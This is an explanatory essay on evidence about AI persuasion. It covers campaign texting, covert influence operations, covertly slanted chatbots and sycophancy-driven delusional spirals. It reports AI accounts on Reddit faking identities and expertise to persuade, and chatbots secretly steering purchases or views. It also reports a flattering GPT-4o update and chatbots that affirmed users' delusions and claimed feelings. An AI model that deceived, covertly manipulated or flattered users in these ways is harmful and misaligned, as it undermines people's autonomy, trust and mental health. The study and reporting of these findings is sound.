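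Voice calls have done worse. In 2024, a company called Civox made almost 1,000 AI calls for Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate in Ohio. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. AI voices have improved since then, but a better voice would not have helped, because these people hung up when the voice told them it was an AI.

### What a million texts would achieve

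Low reply rates make a large difference to the overall effect. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters. If 1.7% reply, it has 17,000 conversations, and if 10–20% of those people stay engaged, 1,700 to 3,400 voters have an exchange comparable to the ones in experiments. The average shift across everyone on the list is

share who reply × share of those who stay × effect on those who stay

The size of the effect depends on the subject. In experiments, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris, while the best models moved opinion on British policies by about 13 points. With a 4-point effect and the lower share of people staying, the average shift is 0.017 × 0.10 × 4, or about 0.007 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

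| Who receives the full effect | Number of voters | Average shift with a 4-point effect | Average shift with a 13-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of those who reply | 1,700 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 20% of those who reply | 3,400 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| Everyone who replies | 17,000 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Everyone on the list | 1,000,000 | 4 | 13 |

The figures in the first two rows may be slightly too low, because people who reply only briefly might still move a little, and an hour-long exchange might shift people more than the typical six-minute one in the election experiment. But people who answer political texts are probably unusual. Many may be keen supporters or angry opponents, and neither group has much room to move in the campaign's direction. The effect would also fade, since only about a third of the shift on candidates remained after a month.

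When Chen and colleagues tested newer chatbots on college fees for illegal immigrants, support rose by about 20 percentage points among people who had the conversation. If the same happened among 1,700 to 3,400 voters, 340 to 680 people would change their answer. That could decide a very close local race if they also changed their vote. But mass influence requires changing the minds of one in ten, or 100,000 of the million people on the list. At the same rate, half the list would have to take part.

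### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign may not care about the average shift if the method is cheap enough. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used two survey experiments and a simulation of real-world conditions to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. They accounted for both whether voters receive a message and whether they then accept it.

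The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of getting one person to receive the message, divided by the share of recipients who accept it. In an invented example, if it cost $5 to bring one voter into a conversation and 8 out of 100 conversations changed someone's mind, each persuaded voter would cost $5 ÷ 0.08, or $62.50. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with chatbots, compared with $100 by the usual methods.

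So chatbots were a quarter to a half cheaper, a useful but modest saving for a campaign. The AI costs very little to run, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably pays for reaching people. The estimate is also somewhat dated, and newer models would lower the cost further because they persuade a larger share of the people they talk to.

A campaign can buy only a limited amount of persuasion at a low price. Once it has texted everyone on its list, it can't get more conversations at the same price from the people who ignored it. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary methods were much easier to scale up, and concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

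### Covert influence operations

Intelligence agencies and their contractors have much less reason to behave well than campaigns in open elections do, and they can pretend to be ordinary citizens. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran.

In its first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised to compare how far such operations spread. The scale has six categories:

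1. The posts stay in one community on one platform.
2. They either reach other communities on that platform or appear on several platforms, but not both.
3. They reach several communities on several platforms.
4. News media outside the platforms repeat them.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify them.
6. They provoke a government response or a serious risk of violence.

Tadepalli considers the operations in OpenAI's reports "hilariously" ineffective. He says none of the five operations rated above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

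The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether people believe it. An operation that drew one man into an extremist group would rate 1, while a hoax that nobody believed could rate 4 if newspapers wrote about it. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a careful agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see it. The failures are therefore better evidence about clumsy operations than about operations in general, although a hidden campaign that changed millions of minds would probably have left some trace.

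These operations may also have had little need for AI, because propagandists could already produce more falsehoods than people would read. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that much of the misleading material in the 2024 American election relied on old techniques, such as text posts and real images taken out of context. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?*, the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, and most people who saw them already agreed with them.

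Coordinated AI accounts could make an unusual opinion look common, which a single account can't do. One operator could run thousands of accounts with different names and personalities, and have them agree with each other in front of a real user. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, call this danger "artificial consensus". It resembles the group pressure in the Peking prison, although a user can leave by closing the app.

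There is much less evidence about whether this works. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they persuaded anyone. He sees many bots on Twitter but no sign that they have any influence. His impression is reasonable, but it is weak evidence because he can only judge the bots he recognises, and he would likely mistake a persuasive one for a person.

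### The Reddit experiment

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows how hard AI accounts can be to detect. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran 33 AI accounts that posted 1,532 comments there without telling anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the comments after the forum's moderators released them.

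The researchers tested three versions of the AI. The first simply argued. The second received a profile of the person it was answering, with gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics guessed by a separate model from the person's earlier posts. For the third, they trained GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, had a language model judge them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers also told the AI not to prioritise ethical considerations.

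Some accounts falsely claimed professional expertise, and others invented personal trauma. One account, arguing against rule by the educated, claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

The accounts seem to have been persuasive. The public totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, and the accounts averaged about 46 comments each. If those accounts were typical, between 13% and 26% of comments earned a delta, though the totals may come from the more successful accounts. The Zurich team reported in a draft paper, since withdrawn, that the AI changed people's views three to six times as often as human commenters did.

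The experiment caused a scandal only after it had ended. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the accounts had faked identities, and that the researchers had profiled them. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The backlash stopped the team from publishing. Jaidka and Ahmed's summary says it also halted the experiment, but their own dates show that the fieldwork was already over.

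Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the tactics in every comment. This table shows some of the most common ones.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 73% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 65% |
| Referring to the other person's identity | 46% |
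| Using a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 44% |
| Claiming an identity | 43% |

Nearly all of the AI comments contained a claim to authority. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human comments didn't, though those comments came from different threads. The AI comments also cited outside sources heavily, which fits the finding that models persuade best when they give many facts. But the analysis doesn't show which tactics worked, because it didn't compare comments that won deltas with comments that didn't.

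This experiment is the best evidence that AI can persuade people who haven't volunteered for a study. Its targets didn't know they were in an experiment, weren't paid to keep reading, and could ignore any comment. But they had posted on a forum where people ask others to change their minds, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. A delta also takes almost no effort to give and may mean only that someone made a good point. Nobody has published evidence on whether these users still held their new opinions a few months later. Part of the effect may also have come from the false identities rather than the arguments.

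### Is attention the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli makes a similar case and adds that people in experiments tend to trust the AI and may not feel strongly about the subject.

The evidence fits this argument quite well. AI did well on Reddit, where people wanted a debate, but got few replies by text, where they hadn't asked for one. Lack of attention would limit even a far more persuasive AI. If only 3,400 people in a million stay to talk, an AI that converts all of them changes only 0.34% of minds.

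There is little evidence that AI persuaders have changed many minds outside experiments, largely because hardly anyone has measured their effect. The texting campaigns counted replies, and OpenAI's scale measures how far posts spread. A campaign could learn much more by splitting the people who reply evenly and at random between a chatbot that argues for the candidate and one that only explains how to vote. If ratings of the candidate had a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the invented car-ban study, about 800 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that would take fewer than 100,000 texts, provided that everyone who replied also answered a survey. Vector had more than 20 times as many conversations as this experiment would need.

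Comparing whole electorates would be nearly hopeless, because under the same assumptions, detecting an average shift of 0.04 points would take more than seven million people in each group. Effects this diffuse could exist in every election without anyone detecting them, which is a good reason not to say that AI persuasion has no effect. But this possibility doesn't support the case for brainwashing, because an effect on one voter in ten would be large enough to detect.

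Underuse probably best explains the lack of results in 2026. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half of that target by July, according to KERA News. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work for Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage". Parsi's 400 conversations could hardly have changed an election even if every one had succeeded. But this explanation will become less convincing with time, because campaigns can adopt new tools quickly. They went from almost no AI advertising to $187 million of it in a single cycle. If chatbots were winning large numbers of votes, campaigns should be using them widely by 2028.

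The attention argument also applies mainly to persuaders who have to interrupt people. Tadepalli deliberately excludes the case of an AI that runs a platform and could manipulate what it recommends. Someone who asks a chatbot about her tax return has also already given it her attention.

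## Could whoever controls a popular chatbot tilt what its users believe?

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These users come back daily with their own questions, and many assume the answers are neutral. Whoever controls the chatbot could slant those answers without seeming to persuade anyone.

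In the best experiment on this question, eight weeks of hidden persuasion had almost no effect on people's views. Slanted AI had much larger effects in experiments where people wrote or shopped with its help. The difference is probably due mainly to how often the subject comes up.

### Where a slant can enter

Much of the text that models learn from comes from the web, so someone could try to influence them by publishing a lot of text there. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda seems to have tried this by putting out millions of articles that hardly anybody reads. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded in 2025 that the articles were meant for chatbots. In its tests, leading chatbots repeated some of the network's false claims. Other researchers found that this happened rarely, and mostly on questions that better sources had not covered. Chatbots can also find such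 articles through web search, so these tests don't show that the network changed what any model learned in training.

Post-training probably matters more. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions from a large survey of American voters, before and after post-training. The models' answers were mostly close to the political centre before it, but afterwards all three answered much like an average strong Democrat. In a wider comparison, all 41 finished models also leaned Democratic, although they looked more moderate next to members of Congress. This lean may well be an accident, but a company could use post-training to produce one deliberately.

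Since August 2023, Chinese law has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A slant can also appear in only one language, so someone who checks only the English answers can miss it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

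The easiest method is to change the hidden instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. An employee can rewrite them in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. In July, after further changes, Grok praised Hitler. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, list Grok among the chatbots openly intended to reflect their owners' views. X users regularly ask Grok to check claims and settle public arguments, according to *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), so its slant can also reach people who never consult it.

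Users noticed both episodes almost immediately because the answers were so strange. They would have had much more trouble noticing that a chatbot consistently mentioned a policy's costs before its benefits.

A chatbot that searches the web also depends on somebody's choice of sources. Before the American midterms in November 2026, OpenAI built Democracy Works, a source of official voting information, into ChatGPT. ChatGPT cited it in 78% of its answers to questions about whom to vote for, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. About a week after the election, none of its answers to these questions cited it. Democracy Works was a sensible source at election time, but a company could promote a partisan one just as easily.

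### Selling books by stealth

Advertising gives companies a financial reason to slant answers, and several are already trying out sponsored content in chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this could work by having 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

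| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

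The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Listing the sponsored books first did little. The effect came mostly from the chatbot's arguments, which worked almost as well when participants knew about the sponsorship. Hiding the intent halved the effect, from about 41 points above chance to about 21, but made the persuasion very hard to spot. Few participants valued their book highly, and only about a third kept it when they could have a $1 bonus instead. But most of those who kept it did so again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Among participants the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

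This is good evidence that a chatbot can secretly steer purchases. But the participants had come to choose a book, had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar title to another, and lost almost nothing if they chose badly. Political views are harder to shift, and most people don't open a chatbot to discuss them.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion under more realistic conditions. Joshua Kalla also worked on the campaign experiments that found no average effect on voters' choice of candidate. For this one, he registered the plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

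1. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against the view the person had held at the start.
2. The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
3. The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

Hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. When the question had only two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

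The open conversation in the third group worked about as well as the ones in earlier experiments, so hidden persuasion probably didn't fail because the participants were unusually stubborn or the policy was unusually hard to argue about. Without the third group, either explanation would have been plausible.

The true effect of the hidden persuasion could be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views might halve that margin, but it would still be larger than the estimated effect of 0.034. The true effect could also be two or three times the estimate, which would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

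This comparison may overstate the relative effect of the open conversation, because researchers usually measure such effects within minutes, whereas an argument that the hidden persuader made in the second week had six weeks to fade. In the earlier election study, about a third of the effect of an open conversation remained after a month. A third of 0.36 is 0.12, which is still more than three times the hidden effect.

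### Why the hidden effect was so small

The simplest explanation is that the policy seldom came up. People ask chatbots to fix emails, explain homework and plan meals, so a chatbot that mentions one economic policy only when it fits naturally may not mention it for weeks. If a hidden conversation about the policy works as well as an open one, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that about one participant in eleven had such a conversation (0.034 / 0.36 = 0.094) and the rest had none. If hiding the intent halves the effect, as it did with books, the figure is closer to one in five. These are rough guesses, but they show that the average effect could be small even if people aren't good at resisting hidden arguments, because most participants may hardly have encountered any.

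Such openings also leave little room for argument. The AI that beat champion debaters made about 37 factual claims per conversation. A chatbot answering a question about a household budget can slip in only one or two claims about tax policy before the answer starts to look odd.

Concealment may matter less than either of these. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI gave them plain facts without trying to persuade them, about as much as when it did try. So an AI doesn't need to argue openly for a side, as long as the conversation is about the right subject. The book experiment is evidence against this, but a chatbot that has to hide that it favors a product can't praise it much, while one used to change a political opinion can just choose which facts to give.

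A chatbot's ordinary political lean seems to have little effect on users, even when they discuss politics with it. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters talk about a policy issue with one of several models. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes moved over 10 percentage points more than in conversations without that instruction. In those uninstructed conversations, the models' own leanings had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as the smallest they had decided in advance would matter. The left-leaning answers that post-training produces are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are moving their users to the left.

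### Writing assistants and short conversations

Slanted AI had larger effects when people had to work on the subject themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made it favour one side, and the researchers had to repeat them throughout the text because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own opinion.

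Jones and Bergen report that the suggestions doubled the number of sentences in people's writing that leaned toward the assistant's position, and raised their stated belief in that position by around 13% in a later survey. Fewer than 20% of participants thought the assistant was biased, and only 30% of those who had disagreed with it beforehand thought so.

A later experiment with 2,500 people, run by a team that included some of the same researchers, covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and fracking. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, participants' views again moved towards the AI's position, and they moved more than when participants read similar suggestions as fixed text. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

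These participants spent several minutes writing an argument about the subject on which the assistant was slanted, and some may have persuaded themselves by putting its case into their own words. Kalla's participants had no such task. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views and made the slant strong, to find out what such a tool could do at its worst. Their result is probably a better guide to a student who writes every essay with the same assistant than to someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

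*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people judged certain acts more harshly or more leniently after short conversations with a covertly slanted chatbot, and that these shifts grew over the following two weeks. In most other research, the effects of persuasion shrink with time. The sample was small, so the result is weak evidence until other studies replicate it.

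### What years of use might add

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The argument is convincing for one policy over two months, but what would happen over ten years is less clear.

That depends mostly on how quickly the effects fade. Suppose that hidden persuasion adds 1 percentage point every eight weeks, and that a fraction *r* of the existing shift survives each eight-week period. The total then levels off at

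1 / (1 − *r*)

If a third of the shift survives every eight weeks, the total never exceeds 1.5 points. It would reach 10 points, the threshold for mass influence, only if nine tenths survived. In the follow-ups of single conversations, the shift faded much faster than that.

But those follow-ups also suggest that some of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh of AI's original effect five to ten months later. If a seventh of each point were permanent, hidden persuasion would add roughly 0.9 points a year and reach 10 points in about 11 years, well before 2045. This calculation assumes that the chatbot never runs out of arguments, that users hear nothing that reverses the effect, and that nobody exposes the scheme for a decade. It also treats the measured 1 point as the true effect, which may be zero. These assumptions are unlikely to all hold, but an eight-week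 experiment can't rule that out.

A weakness in Kalla's argument is that a chatbot may not need to force anyone, because some users ask it outright whom to vote for. In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, Yale researchers studied about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. Once users had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. A slanted recommendation would be much closer to Kalla's open conversation than to his hidden one.

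The Princeton researchers, by contrast, report in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. They asked fixed questions that mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of living, whereas people in the Yale study could go back and forth with the chatbot and explain what they wanted. Auditors who ask only one question at a time may therefore miss the conversations in which a chatbot has the most influence.

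Such conversations are still uncommon in the general population. A Pew survey in October 2026 found that 8% of American adults had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, although another survey with a different question found 40%. If 8% of adults had a slanted conversation and 21 in 100 of them changed their answer, as in Kalla's open conversations, opinion across the population would shift by about 1.7 points. With 40%, it would shift by 8.4 points. That is close to the threshold for mass influence, which also requires most of the shift to last six months.

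Much smaller shifts could decide an election. In the earlier experiments on real elections, an open conversation led about 1 in 25 Americans to switch to supporting the chatbot's candidate, according to Myers and Rosenbluth. In Kalla's experiment, hidden persuasion was 5% to 10% as effective as an open conversation. If the same ratio holds for candidates, hidden persuasion would switch 2 to 4 votes per 1,000 users, or 100,000 to 200,000 among 50 million voters who use the same chatbot. In both 2016 and 2020, the winning margin in several American states was under one percentage point. The company could have chosen the president through a shift too small for any opinion poll to detect, though hardly anyone would call these voters brainwashed.

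### A few suppliers

Much of the concern comes from how few companies are involved. A handful of developers supply the most popular chatbots, and thousands of other businesses build products on their models, so a slant in one model could reach people who have never heard of its developer. AI-written summaries in search engines also reach many people who never decided to consult an AI. The Princeton team cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they see such summaries at least sometimes.

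Ghosh and colleagues also object to the chatbot's format. A search engine returns a page of competing links, while a chatbot usually gives a single, confident answer. They argue that small nudges, such as which facts the answer includes, can add up to significant influence. Kalla's result is evidence against this, though only over eight weeks and on a single policy.

Competition limits how far a company can tilt its users' beliefs, as it did with newspapers and television. A user who distrusts one chatbot can ask another in seconds. This helps much less when rival models share a slant, as they apparently do on the voter survey, because the second chatbot would then confirm what the first one said.

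Companies also have a commercial reason to tell users what they like to hear, which works against any attempt to move them all in one direction. The Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That may push Democrats and Republicans slightly further apart, which is nearly the opposite of giving everyone the same belief.

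The audit also shows that outsiders can detect small slants. It picked up a difference of about a tenth of a point on a scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). The team sent each question four times per user, twice with memory and twice without, and had two AI models rate every answer. Because the questions went through real accounts, a company would have found it hard to recognise the auditors and show them less slanted answers. But the auditors could find a slant only on subjects they asked about. The two rating models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they might also miss a slant that they shared with the chatbot.

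Without audits, a slant might go unnoticed for a long time. In the first of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whom the chatbot had misled rated it about as unbiased as did people who had heard it argue against the theory. The misled group's trust in AI also rose after the conversation, by slightly more than the other group's.

Exposing a chatbot's slant also achieves little if users have no alternative. After Grok's outbursts, anyone could switch to a rival. The Chinese government openly requires chatbots to follow its line, and it blocks the leading foreign ones. Judging by the experiment with students in Beijing, many users may not bother to get around these blocks. A slanted chatbot in such a country would repeat what people already hear from schools and newspapers, and propaganda has had its largest effects under those conditions. We can learn little about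 that situation from Kalla's experiment, because his participants could read whatever else they liked.

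## Can heavy chatbot use distort a person's beliefs or attachments?

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody has slanted it. In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using one for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to get out. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut himself off from his family.

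Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They add that the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 similar cases, and that press reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. There is little doubt that such cases exist, but it is much harder to say how many there are and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

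### How a delusion can build up

A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it. The usually suspected cause in these cases is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a man has slept badly for a week and keeps noticing the number 47.

1. He asks a chatbot whether the number could mean something, half expecting it to say no.
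2. The chatbot tells him he has spotted a pattern that most people would miss, and suggests what it might mean.
3. He returns with a bolder version, that somebody is sending him the number. The chatbot builds on this, because its own earlier agreement is now part of the text it is responding to.
4. A memory feature, which saves details from past conversations, carries the bolder version into the next session.
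5. He spends more evenings with the chatbot and fewer with friends who would call it a coincidence. When his sister does say so, the chatbot helps him explain why she can't see it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at real cases. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

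The 70% includes messages in which the chatbot merely restated what the user had said, as a good listener might, so it sounds worse than it is. The researchers also left out logs that showed no delusions and didn't compare the rest with those of ordinary users. Their study describes what happens in a spiral but can't show that sycophancy started it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found the same escalation. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In most of the groups of conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for confirmation ("am I crazy?"), got it, and built on it. Claude rarely invented facts and mostly agreed with what people already suspected, or gave confident answers to questions nobody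 could answer, such as what an ex-partner was secretly thinking.

### Even a rational user could spiral

To test whether only gullible people fall for this, Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe.

In each of 100 rounds, the user voices one view. If she is 70% sure of something, she says it 70% of the time. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or makes up, evidence for the view she has just voiced. She assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each claim multiplies her odds for the view it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she hears 12 more claims for the falsehood than against it, her odds for the falsehood go from even to about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), which is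 past the 99% confidence that the researchers call catastrophic.

A simulated user's small early lean toward one view tends to grow, because the surer she gets, the more often she voices that view and hears it confirmed. A chatbot that was always sycophantic made half of the simulated users nearly certain of the falsehood. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten did this to more users than an impartial chatbot did.

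Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Each true fact has a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood, so at least one of two will do so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a sycophantic chatbot can usually find a true fact that supports it. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly, and Torres carried on even after he came to suspect sycophancy.

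The simulated user is at such high risk because she hears only from the chatbot. If used as a forecast, the model would predict far more delusions than anyone has observed. It does show that a person with no other source of information needn't be stupid or ill to be misled by something that keeps agreeing with her.

Some experimental evidence supports a milder version of this, far short of delusion, in ordinary people. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cites research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident.

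### Why training rewards agreement

Chatbots flatter people partly because people reward it. During post-training, a company has its model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. In this invented example, an honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and the model learns to flatter.

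According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, realised over the weekend that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on the Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

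OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it, which in hindsight was a sign of its sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the positive test results. It has since promised to add a sycophancy test.

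The withdrawn update can't explain most of the known cases, since it lasted only a few days. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied were with ordinary GPT-4o, and they found that its successor, GPT-5, was still sycophantic. Other companies have the same incentive as OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices. Even a scoring model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier ones higher.

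### How common it is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or seem unusually attached to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of users.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched patient records for psychosis linked to chatbot use (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). In Denmark, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched one region's psychiatric notes for any harm chatbots might have done (Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026).

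| What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 1.5 million Claude conversations, December 2025 | 0.076% |
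| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | The same conversations | 0.048% |
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 Vanderbilt mental-health patients, December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% (28 patients) |
| Possible harm of any kind from chatbot use | Nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.07% (38 patients) |

It would be a mistake to average these shares, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who has fifty conversations in a week counts once for OpenAI and up to fifty times for Anthropic.

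Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At a rate of 0.07%, 560,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Several news reports and medical papers have used this figure, which is easy to misread as the number of people ChatGPT has made psychotic.

Many of the 560,000 users OpenAI flagged would have been ill without ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide. At that rate, about 2.7 million ChatGPT users would have it, nearly five times the number flagged. ChatGPT's users aren't typical of the world's population, and most people with schizophrenia don't show signs of it in a given week's chats, but 560,000 still isn't obviously more than one would expect.

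Detection errors matter a lot when the signs being detected are so rare. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system catches 4 of them but also wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995. OpenAI would then report a rate of 0.07%, and 3 of the 7 flagged users (43%) would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, as OpenAI says only that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

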